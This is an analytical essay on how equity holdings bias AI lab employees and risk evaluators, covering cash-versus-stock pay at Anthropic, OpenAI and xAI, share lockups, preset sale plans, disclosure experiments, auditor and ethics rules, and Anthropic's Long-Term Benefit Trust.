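People believed Kokotajlo about the exit papers mainly because Vox published them. His other claims were harder to check. For instance, he said he had heard that Microsoft tested a version of its Bing search engine in India without approval from a joint safety board. Some OpenAI staff thought that version contained an unreleased model. Microsoft disputed his account at the time. His willingness to lose $1.7 million made it unlikely that he invented the story, but he could have been misinformed, and only someone with access to Microsoft's records could find out.

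Coxon made two claims that people should judge separately. The first was that AI developers sincerely think their technology could wipe out humanity by the end of the decade. His colleagues are well placed to know what people at Anthropic believe, so their support makes it very likely that many insiders do fear extinction. The second was that the danger is real. His colleagues' support is weaker evidence for that, because people who work together and read the same arguments can easily share the same mistake. Coxon also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors. He worried about what the pressure to race would do in future, so nobody could confirm his warning by investigating a particular incident.

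### Is a warning more persuasive from someone with shares?

The public probably did not believe employees who gave up equity, because many people already dismiss talk of extinction as good for business. A participant in a discussion with Joe Carlsmith made this point and recommended having as few visible conflicts of interest as possible when speaking to outsiders.

Giving up shares only partly answers the charge of self-interest. A sceptic who thinks frightening talk raises the value of every AI company could point to Coxon's equity in OpenAI. Someone with no AI shares might still want fame or a job at an advocacy group. Some critics looked for links between Coxon's supporters and safety-advocacy fellowships, though paddo found little substance in their claims.

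Colleagues are less likely to think a call for delay is marketing. A speaker who owns shares can also remind them that they would all lose money. An employee who has refused equity can't say this, and some colleagues may feel that it's easy to be principled when other people would lose the money.

However, a shareholder who gives a warning usually sacrifices much less than it seems. By the earlier estimates, an employee with $4 million in shares has an expected loss of $20,000 from raising an alarm if they have some influence, and $1,000 if they have very little, while forfeiting the shares would cost all $4 million. Hubinger and Marks presumably hold Anthropic equity, as nearly all the company's staff do, and they endorsed Coxon just before a listing that would set its price. They took a risk, though perhaps more with their careers than with their shares. Two posts on X were unlikely to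 change the value of such a large company by much, and two months later investors paid more than the marketed range for its stock.

A sacrifice is also less persuasive if people think the person doesn't care about money. An altruist who has pledged everything to charity gives up little personal comfort if their warning lowers the share price, so colleagues may not see the warning as a sacrifice. If donors compensated people who refuse to sign exit papers, as simeon_c suggested, refusing would be weaker evidence of sincerity, but that might be worthwhile because more people would be free to speak. Another forum user thought the money would do more good funding a lawsuit against OpenAI, because a court would probably reject the company's claim on vested equity and a ruling would protect every former employee.

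The Anthropic employee who said that shares barely affected their decisions had thought fairly seriously about giving up all of theirs. They wanted Anthropic to have someone who was visibly free of bias from equity, in case this proved useful "when things got crazy", though they didn't expect it to improve their own judgement. They kept the equity, but agreed with another participant that this reason is stronger for Carlsmith, who might one day be in a position where people need to trust his judgement.

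### Should it matter who paid a price?

When Adam Scholl proposed that labs pay risk evaluators in cash, one commenter offered what they considered the best objection. If evaluators own as many shares as everyone else, colleagues can see that the evaluators stand to lose money by raising an alarm. Colleagues are also more likely to see them as part of the team and to respect a decision that hurts the company. On this view, the main danger may be that an evaluator raises an alarm and nobody listens.

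Another participant thought this was backwards. An evaluator should estimate the risk as objectively as possible, and the company should then do what it has already committed to do at that level of risk. The process is broken if the outcome depends on how loyal the evaluator seems or how much they gave up to give the warning, just as it would be if the decision to close a bridge depended on whether the inspector owned shares in it.

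The first commenter agreed with all of this but didn't expect labs to have a process that good. Even a careful company would struggle to specify its response to every test result in advance. At Anthropic, for example, senior officials decide whether a risk assessment is adequate, so an evaluator may have to persuade them.

The disagreement is about two probabilities. Let r be the chance that an evaluator warns about a dangerous model, and h the chance that the company stops the model if the evaluator does. The chance that the company stops the model because of the evaluator is r × h. Equity might lower r by biasing the evaluator, and raise h by making the warning more persuasive.

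| Evaluator's pay | Raises the alarm (r) | Company acts on it (h) | Company stops the model (r × h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Equity, mild bias | 60% | 70% | 42% |
| Equity, strong bias | 40% | 70% | 28% |

I invented these numbers, and nobody seems to have measured either effect.

The commenter who raised the objection still concluded that labs should pay risk evaluators in cash, and that seems right. Evaluators can persuade colleagues in other ways, such as showing them the test results, but an evaluator who has unknowingly explained away a problem won't raise an alarm at all.

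Evaluators also spend much of their time reporting that a model is safe enough to release, and owning equity makes those reports less credible. If Tom, who owns $4 million in shares, says that a model is dangerous, his colleagues may trust him more because he stands to lose money, but outsiders have a reason to trust him less when he says that a model is safe. A lab that wants the public to believe its reassurances therefore benefits from paying evaluators in cash, even if their judgement would have been just as good with shares.

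## Can an employee refuse equity, and which labs offer pay without it?

An employee can turn down equity without the lab's agreement, but the lab must agree to offer a pay package without stock. As of early December 2026, no frontier lab appears to advertise such a package, and nobody seems to have published a count of the labs that would agree to one privately.

That result comes from careers pages, job adverts and news reports, which show a lab's standard terms. Individual contracts are private, so a few employees may already be paid without stock, and outsiders wouldn't know.

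### What the labs advertise

At the end of November 2026, Anthropic's careers page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, listed "competitive salary and equity packages" and the donation match, but listed no cash alternative to equity. Anthropic's job adverts also include equity in the package for full-time employees.

OpenAI offers equity even to people whose work involves judging its models. Its advert for a senior safety role, *Researcher, Robustness & Safety Training*, lists a salary of $380,000 to $500,000 plus "generous equity". The duties include evaluating the safety of OpenAI's models and identifying areas of risk. OpenAI offers the same salary range, plus equity, for a role researching the safety of AI systems that improve themselves and for another in safety oversight.

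Elon Musk's xAI, which makes the Grok models, has been part of his rocket company SpaceX since February 2026 and now recruits as SpaceXAI. SpaceXAI's careers page, *Build AI that advances humanity*, describes "cash and equity-based compensation packages". Its job listing for a lawyer, *Senior Employment Counsel*, also offers equity.

The closest thing to a no-stock offer is in SpaceX's *Member of Technical Staff, Special Programs*, an advert for engineers who connect models such as Grok to government systems. They earn a salary of $150,000 to $350,000 and may also receive shares, options or "long-term cash awards". Nothing in the advert suggests that they can choose which. A long-term cash award would normally remove their exposure to the share price, but they might still have to stay for years to collect it.

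xAI's staff did get a choice once. When SpaceX bought the company, each xAI share became 0.1433 of a SpaceX share. Wang (2026), in *Exclusive-SpaceX, xAI set share exchange ratio at 0.1433, source says*, reports that some executives could take $75.46 in cash for each xAI share instead. Employees could also sell their xAI shares back to the company, according to The Decoder. SpaceX shares were then valued at just under $527, so the stock and the cash were worth almost exactly the same. Someone with 10,000 xAI shares could have had 1,433 SpaceX shares or about $755,000. This was a real exchange of equity for cash at a frontier lab, but it covered shares that people already held, not the grants they would receive later.

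### How the labs compare

Employees who can sell their shares soon after vesting don't need the lab's help to turn them into cash, so the table below also covers how easy the shares are to sell.

Anthropic's staff can sell in stages. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reports that directors other than the founders, officers, and current and former employees and consultants could sell up to 315 million shares between them on the first day of trading. The lockup then ends bit by bit. Four releases of between 303 million and 353 million shares run from December 15 to February 2, and another 1.7 billion shares follow the company's annual results. (These later releases include stock that belongs to outside investors.)

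OpenAI is still private, so its staff mostly depend on share sales the company organises. It had completed at least eight by June 2026, according to Wilson. Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Moves Up Vesting Schedule for Employee Shares Before IPO* (2026) explains that SpaceX moved a vesting date from May to April 2026, which would give staff more stock to sell when the company went public. Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft have traded publicly for years, and their employees can usually sell vested shares outside blackout periods.

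Meta's hiring terms became partly public during its recruiting drive in 2025. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* describes offers that included large cash bonuses and compensation for the equity recruits would forfeit by leaving their current employer.

| Lab | Form of equity | How easily staff can sell | Published choice of cash | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Options and restricted stock units | In stages, as the lockup ends | None advertised | Anthropic, MarketWatch |
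| OpenAI | Stock (profit participation units until 2025) | Mainly in company-run sales | None advertised | OpenAI, Wilson |
| xAI (part of SpaceX) | Stock and options | Current rules unknown | One-off choice at the 2026 merger. Cash awards possible in some jobs | SpaceX, Wang, The Decoder |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet restricted stock | On the open market once vested | Unknown | The Information |
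| Meta | Meta stock, exact form unknown | On the open market once vested | Unknown, though some 2025 offers included large cash bonuses | *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* |
| Microsoft | Microsoft stock, exact form unknown | On the open market once vested | Unknown | Stock market listing only |

The evidence that labs don't advertise pay packages without stock is therefore reasonably good for Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, and thin for the other three. Even less is public about pay at Mistral in France, DeepSeek in China, or Safe Superintelligence, a start-up led by OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. Any of them might offer cash instead of stock to people who ask.

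### Would a private request succeed?

There seems to be no public account of an ordinary lab employee asking to be paid without stock. A lab might refuse because it would lose some of its hold over the employee and need cash to replace the stock, and because other staff might ask for the same deal.

But labs already write unusual contracts for people they badly want, as Meta did in 2025. A company that can value a rival's unvested stock to compensate a recruit can also value its own. Few risk evaluators have the bargaining power of Meta's star recruits, but they would be asking for much less, since a no-stock package changes the form of their pay and not the amount.

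Someone can hold the most senior job at a frontier lab without equity, as Sam Altman has at OpenAI. News reports in September 2024 suggested that he was about to receive a large stake, but a denial followed within days. One investor told Fortune (2024) that it was unusual for Altman to have no equity in the first place. However, OpenAI paid him a salary of less than $100,000, so he did not receive cash in place of equity.

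A candidate loses little by asking to decline equity. At Anthropic the request might help, because the company asks candidates what they would do if its stock fell to zero, and a candidate who has tried to turn the stock down can answer convincingly.

### Refusing before signing

It is simplest to refuse equity before signing a contract, when there is nothing to give back. The lab may then raise the salary, leave it unchanged or insist on its standard terms. If OpenAI left it unchanged, a safety researcher on $500,000 who would otherwise have received the company's average stock pay of $1.5 million would lose three quarters of their total pay. (The average includes star researchers, so the real loss in this job may well be smaller.)

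A no-stock package avoids that loss, but it replaces only what the equity is worth when the offer is made. Suppose someone joined Anthropic when a share was worth $2.91, the average strike price of its employees' options, and chose $100,000 in cash over $100,000 in restricted stock units. At the listing price of $83, they would have missed out on stock worth about $2.85 million. Nobody could have counted on that gain when they joined, and a lot of start-up stock ends up worthless, but anyone who asks for cash should expect some of their colleagues to get much richer.

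An employee who wants no financial stake in the company's share price also needs the refusal to cover later grants, including bonuses paid in shares. Otherwise the conflict of interest may return at the first annual review.

Employees who refuse equity could still hold what Anthropic calls Class E stock, which carries limited votes but no economic rights, if Anthropic issued it to them. Mowshowitz reads the rules as letting the founders and employees together overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board. Employees with only Class E shares could help decide whether to overrule the trustees without gaining or losing money on the share price.

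### Giving up a grant before it vests

After signing, an employee can ask the lab to cancel any unvested equity. The lab might agree to pay cash instead, but it already has a signed contract, so the employee probably has less leverage than a candidate with a rival offer.

Maya, the engineer whose 48,000 restricted stock units vest over four years, had 30,000 unvested units at month 18. They were worth $1.5 million at $50 a share, and 1,000 of them were due to vest each month. If she became a risk evaluator that month and the lab agreed to replace the unvested units with cash at that price, it would pay her $50,000 a month for the next 30 months. She would no longer gain or lose money on those units when the share price moved.

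She would still have two conflicts of interest. The monthly payments would stop if she left or got fired, so she would have as much reason as before to keep her job. She would also own 14,400 vested shares, worth $720,000, until she could sell them. A lab that moves existing staff into evaluation and replaces only their unvested equity may leave them with large holdings of company stock.

If the lab cancels the units and pays nothing, Maya gives up $1.5 million and keeps her salary. If she resigned, she would lose both the units and the salary. Jacob Coxon lost his unvested Anthropic equity by resigning, but this seems uncommon among people who leave over safety. Axios notes that others, particularly at Google, resigned after years of work, presumably with vested stock.

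### Giving up equity after it vests

Vested shares already belong to the employee, so refusing them means giving them away. Returning them to the lab mainly benefits its other shareholders. Selling them also ends the employee's exposure to the share price, and it leaves the employee with money to spend or donate. Giving them up therefore makes sense mostly for someone who can't sell or who wants to make a public point.

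Giving back shares can also be expensive. In the United States, employees generally owe income tax when restricted stock units turn into shares, and they might still have to pay it if they later give the shares back.

An employee who leaves vested options unexercised has put off the decision, not refused the equity. They can change their mind at any time before the options expire, and a rise in the share price still makes them richer. To end this exposure, they would have to give up the options in writing.

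The Anthropic employee who said that shares barely affected their decisions had considered giving up all their equity, either by committing it irrevocably to charity or by never taking possession of it. They spoke of "finding a way" to do this, which suggests that Anthropic had no standard form for it.

If the employee had committed all their equity to charity, causes they cared about would have had a stake in Anthropic's share price until the charities sold. Never taking possession of the equity would have avoided this, but those causes would have received nothing from the grant. In the end, the employee made a legally binding pledge of half their equity.

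### Cash choices at Amazon and Tesla

Large technology companies have already let staff choose between stock and cash. The Information reports that Amazon decided to let many of its US corporate employees take a quarter less stock the following year in exchange for more cash. The offer was for middle and lower-level staff.

Tesla went further and made cash the default for many awards, though employees could still ask for stock, according to internal documents seen by The Information. Employees receive these awards when they join, change roles or are promoted, and after annual performance reviews. Local laws excluded staff in New York, Ohio and Louisiana from the scheme, so a lab with offices in several states might need more than one version.

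These schemes show that a company can offer a large workforce the choice of cash. Amazon and Tesla had an advantage over a private lab because their shares have a daily stock market price. But Anthropic now has a market price too, and OpenAI can use the price from its latest share sale. SpaceX set a cash price for xAI's shares when xAI was private.

Neither scheme seems to have been designed to address conflicts of interest, and a lab would have to change either scheme to use it for that purpose. Under Amazon's terms, an evaluator due $1 million in stock would still get $750,000 of it.

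Tesla's default could remove all of an employee's new stock, but employees make the final choice, and people who believe in a company are the most likely to ask for its shares. If an evaluation team had this choice, Priya, who trusts her employer and tends to explain away bad results, might well choose stock, while a more suspicious colleague took the cash. The lab would then have removed equity from the person whose judgement it was least likely to distort. An individual can benefit from the choice, but a lab that wants an evaluation team with no exposure to its share price has to pay everyone on the team in cash instead of stock.

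### What it would cost a lab

When Adam Scholl proposed in 2024 that labs pay risk evaluators in cash, some people objected that labs might not have enough of it. One commenter estimated that a large lab paid its mid-level engineers and researchers $800,000 to $900,000 a year, about two thirds of it in equity. Replacing that equity with cash for 1,000 people would take about $600 million a year.

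But Scholl's proposal covered only the people who evaluate risks. If a lab had 50 of them (a guess, since labs don't publish the number), the same estimate gives $30 million a year. Equity has grown since then. OpenAI's averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, according to projections that Quartz says the company shared with investors. At that rate, 50 people would cost $75 million a year.

| Basis for the estimate | Equity per person per year | 50 risk evaluators | 1,000 employees |
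|---|---|---|---|
| Forum estimate, 2024 | $600,000 | $30 million | $600 million |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | under $1.28 million | under $64 million | under $1.28 billion |
| OpenAI, 2025 average | $1.5 million | $75 million | $1.5 billion |

(The Anthropic figure is an upper limit, because $1.28 million is the average for all forms of pay, including salaries.)

OpenAI could find $75 million even though it loses a lot of money. That is a little over 1 percent of the $6 billion or so it spent on stock pay in 2025, and about 0.6 percent of its revenue that year. Anthropic could find $64 million even more easily. Mowshowitz calculates from its prospectus that the company had $131 billion on hand before its listing and a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. It then raised roughly $91 billion by selling new shares. Anthropic has also committed to spending about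 $800 billion on computing power, but $64 million is less than a hundredth of 1 percent of that.

The lab also wouldn't be $75 million poorer, because it would keep the shares it had planned to give the evaluators. If it needed the money, it could sell those shares to investors and pay the evaluators with the proceeds. Existing shareholders would own the same fraction of the company either way. At Anthropic's share price on December 3, raising $75 million would mean selling about 620,000 of its roughly 13.4 billion shares.

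The objection about cash is much stronger for a whole workforce. Muppidi and Mascarenhas, in *AI Investors’ Dilution Dilemma; Dueling Open Letters for Maguire*, report that OpenAI's stock pay in 2024 came to $4.4 billion, or 119 percent of its revenue. The company could not have paid that in cash from revenue even if it had spent nothing else. Stock pay was a smaller share of revenue in 2025, but paying it in cash would still have been a huge extra burden for a company that was losing money. A shortage of cash is a good explanation for paying thousands of people in stock, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI pays a few dozen risk evaluators that way.

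The cost depends heavily on who counts as an evaluator. People in the 2024 discussion mentioned company leaders, safety staff and the testers who try to make models misbehave. One participant would have felt safer if no technical or policy employee had equity. At OpenAI's average of $1.5 million per person, 500 people would cost $750 million a year, close to 6 percent of its 2025 revenue. A lab would also have to decide who makes the final decision on a release and how much other employees can influence it. Employees might then hesitate to move into evaluation, because they would have to give up future equity grants.

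Evaluators might also want more than a dollar of cash for each dollar of stock, especially if they expect the share price to rise sharply. If OpenAI had to pay 50 percent extra, 50 evaluators would cost $112.5 million a year instead of $75 million. That premium would cost shareholders money, but OpenAI could afford it.

At the listing price, 50 evaluators with Anthropic's average holding would already have had about $2.2 billion in stock, around 34 times the most that a year of replacement pay would cost. Anthropic doesn't have to buy that stock, because the evaluators can sell it to other investors as the lockup ends. Until they sell, switching them to cash pay would stop their holdings from growing but leave most of the conflict of interest in place.

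## What can an employee or a lab do short of refusing equity?

Employees who accept equity can still reduce the conflict of interest. They might sell their shares, live as if the shares were worthless, tell people what they own, stay out of certain decisions, or take a job that doesn't pay in lab stock.

The table separates the three effects of equity on the employee from the suspicion it can cause in other people.

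| What the employee does | Price exposure | Reason to stay until vesting | Company's hold after departure | Appearance of bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sells shares as soon as allowed | Ends for sold shares, continues for unvested ones | Unchanged | Ends for sold shares | Smaller |
| Arranges sales in advance | Falls on a fixed timetable | Unchanged | Falls on a fixed timetable | Smaller |
| Hedges (bets against the shares) | Could end, but companies often forbid it | Mostly unchanged | Mostly unchanged | Unclear |
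| Lives on salary | Unchanged, but a loss hurts less | Weaker | Weaker | Unchanged |
| Discloses their holdings | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | Smaller or larger |
| Steps aside from a decision | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | Gone for that decision |
| Moves to a job without lab stock | Continues until old shares are sold | Gone | Continues until old shares are sold | Much smaller once old shares are sold |

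### Selling shares as they vest

Suppose Priya's lab is publicly traded and grants her $1.5 million in restricted stock units every year. Each grant vests evenly over four years, the share price is steady, and she sells every share on the day it vests. After a few years she has four grants vesting at once. Just after a new one arrives, her unvested stock is worth

$1.5 million × (1 + 0.75 + 0.5 + 0.25) = $3.75 million

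This falls to $2.25 million just before the next grant, so she has about $3 million at stake on average. A 5 percent fall in the price would cost her about $150,000. If she had kept all her shares for eight years, she would have had $12 million at stake. Selling greatly reduces the amount she has at stake, but she can't get it below $2.25 million while the grants continue.

Her lab could lower that floor. If it granted stock one year at a time, as the technology companies Stripe, Lyft and Coinbase began doing in 2021, her unvested stock would average $750,000. Or it could promise her $125,000 worth of shares each month, valued at the price on the day it delivers them. If the price fell before then, she would get more shares, and if she sold them at once she would have almost no price exposure. This is close to paying her in cash, but the lab doesn't need to have the cash.

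Selling shares does less for someone who mainly wants the money for charity. The Anthropic employee who said that shares barely affected their decisions expects colleagues to fund similar causes, and so estimates that without their own equity they would still have 99 percent as much altruistic reason to want the company to succeed.

### What stops people from selling

Andrew Ho, a researcher, left OpenAI in late July 2026 after eight months. Roytburg (2026) reports in *‘I’m just stuck’* that Ho had about $700,000 in shares, a large part of his wealth, and couldn't legally sell them until OpenAI listed and the lockup ended. Ho thought the price could fall by half, and advised his former colleagues to sell in tender offers whenever they were eligible. OpenAI's August share purchase was open to former staff, but it's unclear whether Ho could take part.

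Ho had left to start a company that sells training data to AI labs. If he had instead joined a group that evaluates OpenAI's models, he would still have had a conflict of interest.

Anthropic's staff couldn't freely sell their shares before its listing. In May 2026 the company warned that any transfer of its stock, or of "any interest" in it, was void without board approval, according to Axios' *Anthropic raises alarm over secondary share sales* (2026).

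The listing replaced that rule with a lockup. MarketWatch puts the total under lockup at about 15.5 billion shares, including shares obtainable through options and restricted stock units. The releases up to February 2 cover about 1.6 billion, a little over a tenth. For most holders the 180-day limit ends on May 17, 2027, but the founders may have to wait a full year to sell everything, according to Canelakes. So the people with the most influence over a model's release will be among the last able to sell their shares.

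Companies and their banks use lockups to keep insiders from flooding the market with shares. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026) quotes a venture investor who worries that expiring lockups could contribute to a wider fall in share prices. Lockups are contracts, and companies have some choice over their terms. The Information's *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook* reports that in August Anthropic was considering both letting existing shareholders sell in the listing and using longer lockups than usual.

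A lab could negotiate for its risk evaluators to be allowed to sell their shares early. If Anthropic had 50 evaluators with average holdings, together they would own about 27 million shares. Investors traded 857 million shares on the first day, so the market could probably have absorbed the evaluators' shares without much trouble.

Even after a lockup ends, an employee's sales must comply with the company's insider trading policy, according to the standard prospectus wording in Cooley's *Shares Eligible for Future Sale*. This is a particular problem for risk evaluators. If an evaluator has just found that an important model is dangerous and investors don't know, selling shares could be insider trading. The evaluator may have to keep them until the news is public and the price has already fallen.

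### Arranging sales in advance

An employee can arrange share sales in advance through a 10b5-1 plan, named after an American securities rule. The employee sets the dates, amounts or prices of the sales while they have no important inside information, and the sales can then go ahead whatever they learn later. Since a rule change in 2022, ordinary employees have had to wait 30 days between adopting a plan and making the first sale, and directors and senior officers at least 90 days.

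In July 2026, Reuters carried a report that Anthropic was considering making all its employees sell through preset plans after the listing. According to 董 in *Anthropic考虑IPO后要求所有员工按固定计划卖股，打破行业惯例*, the company hadn't decided. It wanted to keep sharing information freely with staff without exposing them to accusations of insider trading, and the plans would also spread their sales over a longer period. The requirement would have been very unusual, since only 13 percent of the large American companies in the S&P 100 required or encouraged even directors and executives to trade only through such plans. There seems to be no public report that Anthropic adopted it.

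Preset sales would suit risk evaluators, because a sincere optimist like Priya couldn't keep putting off the sale hoping for a higher price. But large, infrequent sales create a small temptation to delay a warning. Suppose Tom's plan sells $1 million of his shares in ten days, and he has just found something alarming. By the earlier estimates, a warning adds 10 percentage points to the chance of a delay that lowers the price by 5 percent, so waiting until after the sale to report it would save him an expected $5,000. If the plan sold his $4 million in equal weekly amounts over a year, waiting until after the next sale would save him less than $400.

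### Hedging, and living on salary

Hedging means making a second investment that gains when the first one loses. Someone with $4 million in Anthropic shares could in principle bet the same amount that their price will fall, and would then have no financial reason to care whether the price rose or fell.

The simplest way to bet against one's own company is to sell its shares short, which American law forbids directors and senior officers of listed companies to do. The law doesn't generally forbid ordinary employees to hedge, but many companies' insider trading policies do, and lockup agreements usually do too.

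Betting against other AI companies is easier to arrange, but it may not work. If Anthropic delays a model and its customers move to Google, an Anthropic employee who bet against Google could lose on both the equity and the bet. It's also legally risky. In 2024 an American jury found Matthew Panuwat, a drug company employee, liable for insider trading because he had used confidential news about his employer to buy options in a different drug company. An evaluator who learned of an alarming test result and bet against other AI companies' stocks could face a similar claim.

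An employee can live on salary, much as Joe Carlsmith planned to do, without anyone's permission. This wouldn't reduce the loss in dollars if the shares fell, but the loss would matter less to the employee, and it would be easier to resign before the equity vested or to criticise a former employer that controlled the shares.

Outsiders can't see whether someone is living this way, so it does little for public trust. It also wouldn't help someone like Priya much if her optimism comes from feeling attached to the company. But it's probably the best first step for an employee who can't sell yet.

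### Can disclosure make things worse?

Carlsmith has been open about his conflict of interest. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy who later joined Anthropic, was also open about his. When he wrote about AI, he for years told readers that his wife, Anthropic's president Daniela Amodei, held significant equity in Anthropic and OpenAI, which let them decide how far to trust him.

That decision is harder than it sounds. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) asked students to estimate the value of jars of coins they saw only briefly and from a distance. Other students, acting as advisers, examined the jars up close and suggested a value. Some advisers earned more if the estimator was accurate, others if the estimator guessed high. In one version, the estimator knew the adviser would profit from a high guess.

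| Adviser's pay | Average suggestion | Average guess by estimators |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards accuracy | $16.48 | $14.21 |
| Rewards high guesses, not disclosed | $20.16 | $16.81 |
| Rewards high guesses, disclosed | $24.16 | $18.14 |

Disclosure led advisers to raise their suggestions by another $4. Estimators trusted the advice less, but not enough to offset the increase, so their guesses rose by $1.33. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers may exaggerate because they expect estimators to discount their advice, and may feel less guilty about biased advice once they have given a warning.

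The students were strangers playing for small sums, while evaluators at a lab have reputations to protect and colleagues who can check their work. Still, the experiment is a good reason not to assume that disclosure is enough. Priya might tell everyone about her $4 million, feel that she had dealt with the problem, and then look less hard for her own mistakes.

Disclosure works better if it changes what people do. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein found that advisers who had to disclose conflicts of interest were more likely to avoid them when they could. A lab could apply this by publishing its evaluators' holdings with its risk reports, provided evaluators can sell their shares or choose cash instead. Readers would also need enough information to check the findings, because they can't tell from an evaluator's shareholding how much to adjust a risk estimate.

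### Rules for auditors and officials

U.S. securities rules bar members of an audit team from owning any shares in the company they audit, even if they disclose them. The ban also covers their spouses and the partners in the lead auditor's office. The company still pays the accounting firm, so the firm still has a reason to please it. Experiments by Moore and colleagues suggest that just working for one side may bias people's estimates.

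American officials have more options. A criminal law, 18 U.S.C. 208, bars federal employees from taking part in a particular matter that would directly and predictably affect their own finances or those of a spouse or minor child. They generally have to sell the investment or step aside from the matter. Those who have to sell can often postpone the tax by moving the money into government bonds or diversified funds.

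Ethics rules for officials have long exempted small holdings, such as up to $15,000 in a listed company when a decision concerns specific parties. The average Anthropic employee's holding at the listing was almost 3,000 times that limit. Officials can also get waivers. In 2025 the White House gave one to David Sacks, its adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, for his remaining investments in AI companies.

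Stepping aside, or recusal, works for an official who has plenty of other work, but a risk evaluator at Anthropic who stepped aside from everything that might affect the company's value would have almost nothing left to do. Recusal makes more sense for someone who is only occasionally involved, such as a senior researcher with $100 million in shares whom the lab asks to review a release. A lab could also let evaluators with large holdings run the tests but leave the written verdict to colleagues who own very little. But those colleagues would often be recent recruits, with less experience and less confidence to contradict senior staff.

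### Working somewhere that doesn't grant lab stock

Several researchers have left the labs for organisations that assess AI from outside. Beth Barnes left OpenAI and later founded METR, which tests AI models. Paul Christiano, who had also worked at OpenAI, became head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute in 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo now runs a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress.

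People in these jobs receive no new lab equity but may still own old shares, so an outside evaluator also needs rules about existing holdings. Staff at the UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the British government, are civil servants. The Civil Service Management Code requires them to declare shareholdings that they could benefit through their official position, and bars them from decisions that could affect the value of their investments. Their department can also tell them to sell their shares.

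METR has said it doesn't accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. That keeps it from depending on fees, but it doesn't settle whether its staff may own shares in a company METR evaluates, and METR doesn't seem to publish a rule on this. An outside group that wants the public to trust it could adopt the auditors' rule, with a grace period for people like Ho who can't sell.

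Leaving a lab has drawbacks for safety as well as for the employee. Outside evaluators usually depend on the lab for access, and they have less chance than employees do to notice a problem early or to persuade the people who can fix it. The lab will probably also replace the employee with someone who accepts equity. An employee who leaves to avoid bias may therefore improve outside scrutiny without making the lab's own judgement any less biased.

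### Giving decisions to people without shares

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, who have no financial interest in the company, can elect four of its seven directors. The current trustees are Chris Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist; Neil Buddy Shah, a global health executive; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security research group; and Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). The fifth seat was empty in October.

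The directors whom the trustees elect may own shares, and at least some probably do, since non-founder directors were among those allowed to sell on the first day of trading. Two directors, Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, make up the board's safety and risk committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. To extend the trustees' independence to decisions about models, Anthropic could pay that committee's members only in cash.

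Employees can also override the trustees' choice for one board seat. Of the four directors the trustees elect, one holds a "designated" seat. If the trustees fill that seat, or remove its holder without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the decision and put it to a staff vote, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026). KSL reports that Daniela Amodei sits on that committee. Amodei, a co-founder with billions of dollars in stock, could therefore help refer a decision by trustees who own no shares to employees who own many. This applies to only one of seven seats, but the director in that seat could cast the deciding vote if the other six were evenly split on whether to delay a model.

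A trustee without shares may also hope for a job that comes with them. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court judge, left the trust in August 2026 to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. There's no sign that the prospect of a job affected his work as a trustee. Still, the American ethics law counts an employer as one of an official's financial interests while the two are negotiating a job, and audit team members generally have to wait a year before taking a senior financial reporting job at a client. Anthropic may have a similar rule for trustees, but outsiders can't check because the trust agreement isn't public, as loops (2026) points out in *Anthropic's corporate structure*.

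Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) also describes the trust as opaque, but says the trust can stop company decisions. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, asks who would get to say no if Anthropic's commercial interests conflicted with its mission. The trustees would be in a stronger position with a few technical staff of their own, paid in cash, who could examine a model without relying on shareholders for the facts.

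### Windfall equity

One participant in the discussion of Adam Scholl's proposal suggested replacing ordinary shares with "windfall equity", which would pay out only if the company or the world produced AI that was safely making the world much better.

Suppose Tom has windfall equity that would pay him $4 million if a good outcome arrives. His lab can release a model now, with a 2 percent chance of an accident that would ruin that outcome, or wait until the danger has gone. Releasing it now would cost him an expected $80,000, while waiting would cost him nothing as long as the good outcome still arrives. With ordinary shares, a delay could cost him $200,000, so windfall equity gives him a much better reason to be careful about harm to strangers.

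A lot depends on whether it pays out for any lab's success or only for his own lab's. If only his own lab's success counts, and waiting adds a 10 percent chance that a rival gets there first, the delay costs him an expected $400,000, which would again give him a strong reason to hurry.

Somebody also has to decide whether AI has turned out well. The lab's directors would be judging their own company, and many of its staff would lose money if the answer was no. An outside panel would be less biased, but it would still have to weigh cured diseases against lost jobs, or decide whether a powerful AI system that seems safe in 2035 will still be safe in 2045. Employees probably wouldn't accept much windfall equity in place of cash if their payment depended on such a vague test.

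Under an older proposal, the Windfall Clause, a lab promises to give away a share of its profits if they become enormous. This avoids part of the problem because accountants can measure profits, but somebody still has to choose how to spend the money. *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* objects that "the benefit of all humanity" is very subjective, and that a chief executive who controlled the donations would gain a great deal of power by winning the race. In some game-theory models, however, labs that share their windfalls have less reason to cut corners. Whether the clause would make the race worse probably depends on who controls the money.

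A lab could make windfall equity more practical by paying it unless certain harms occur, because it is easier to identify a disaster than to judge whether the world has become better. For example, it could hold back part of an evaluator's pay for ten years, and cancel it if an independent inquiry found that a model they had approved had caused a major disaster. British banks similarly delay part of senior bankers' bonuses for years and can cancel it for misconduct. Under this scheme, though, evaluators would have a reason to hide accidents and might reject safe models.

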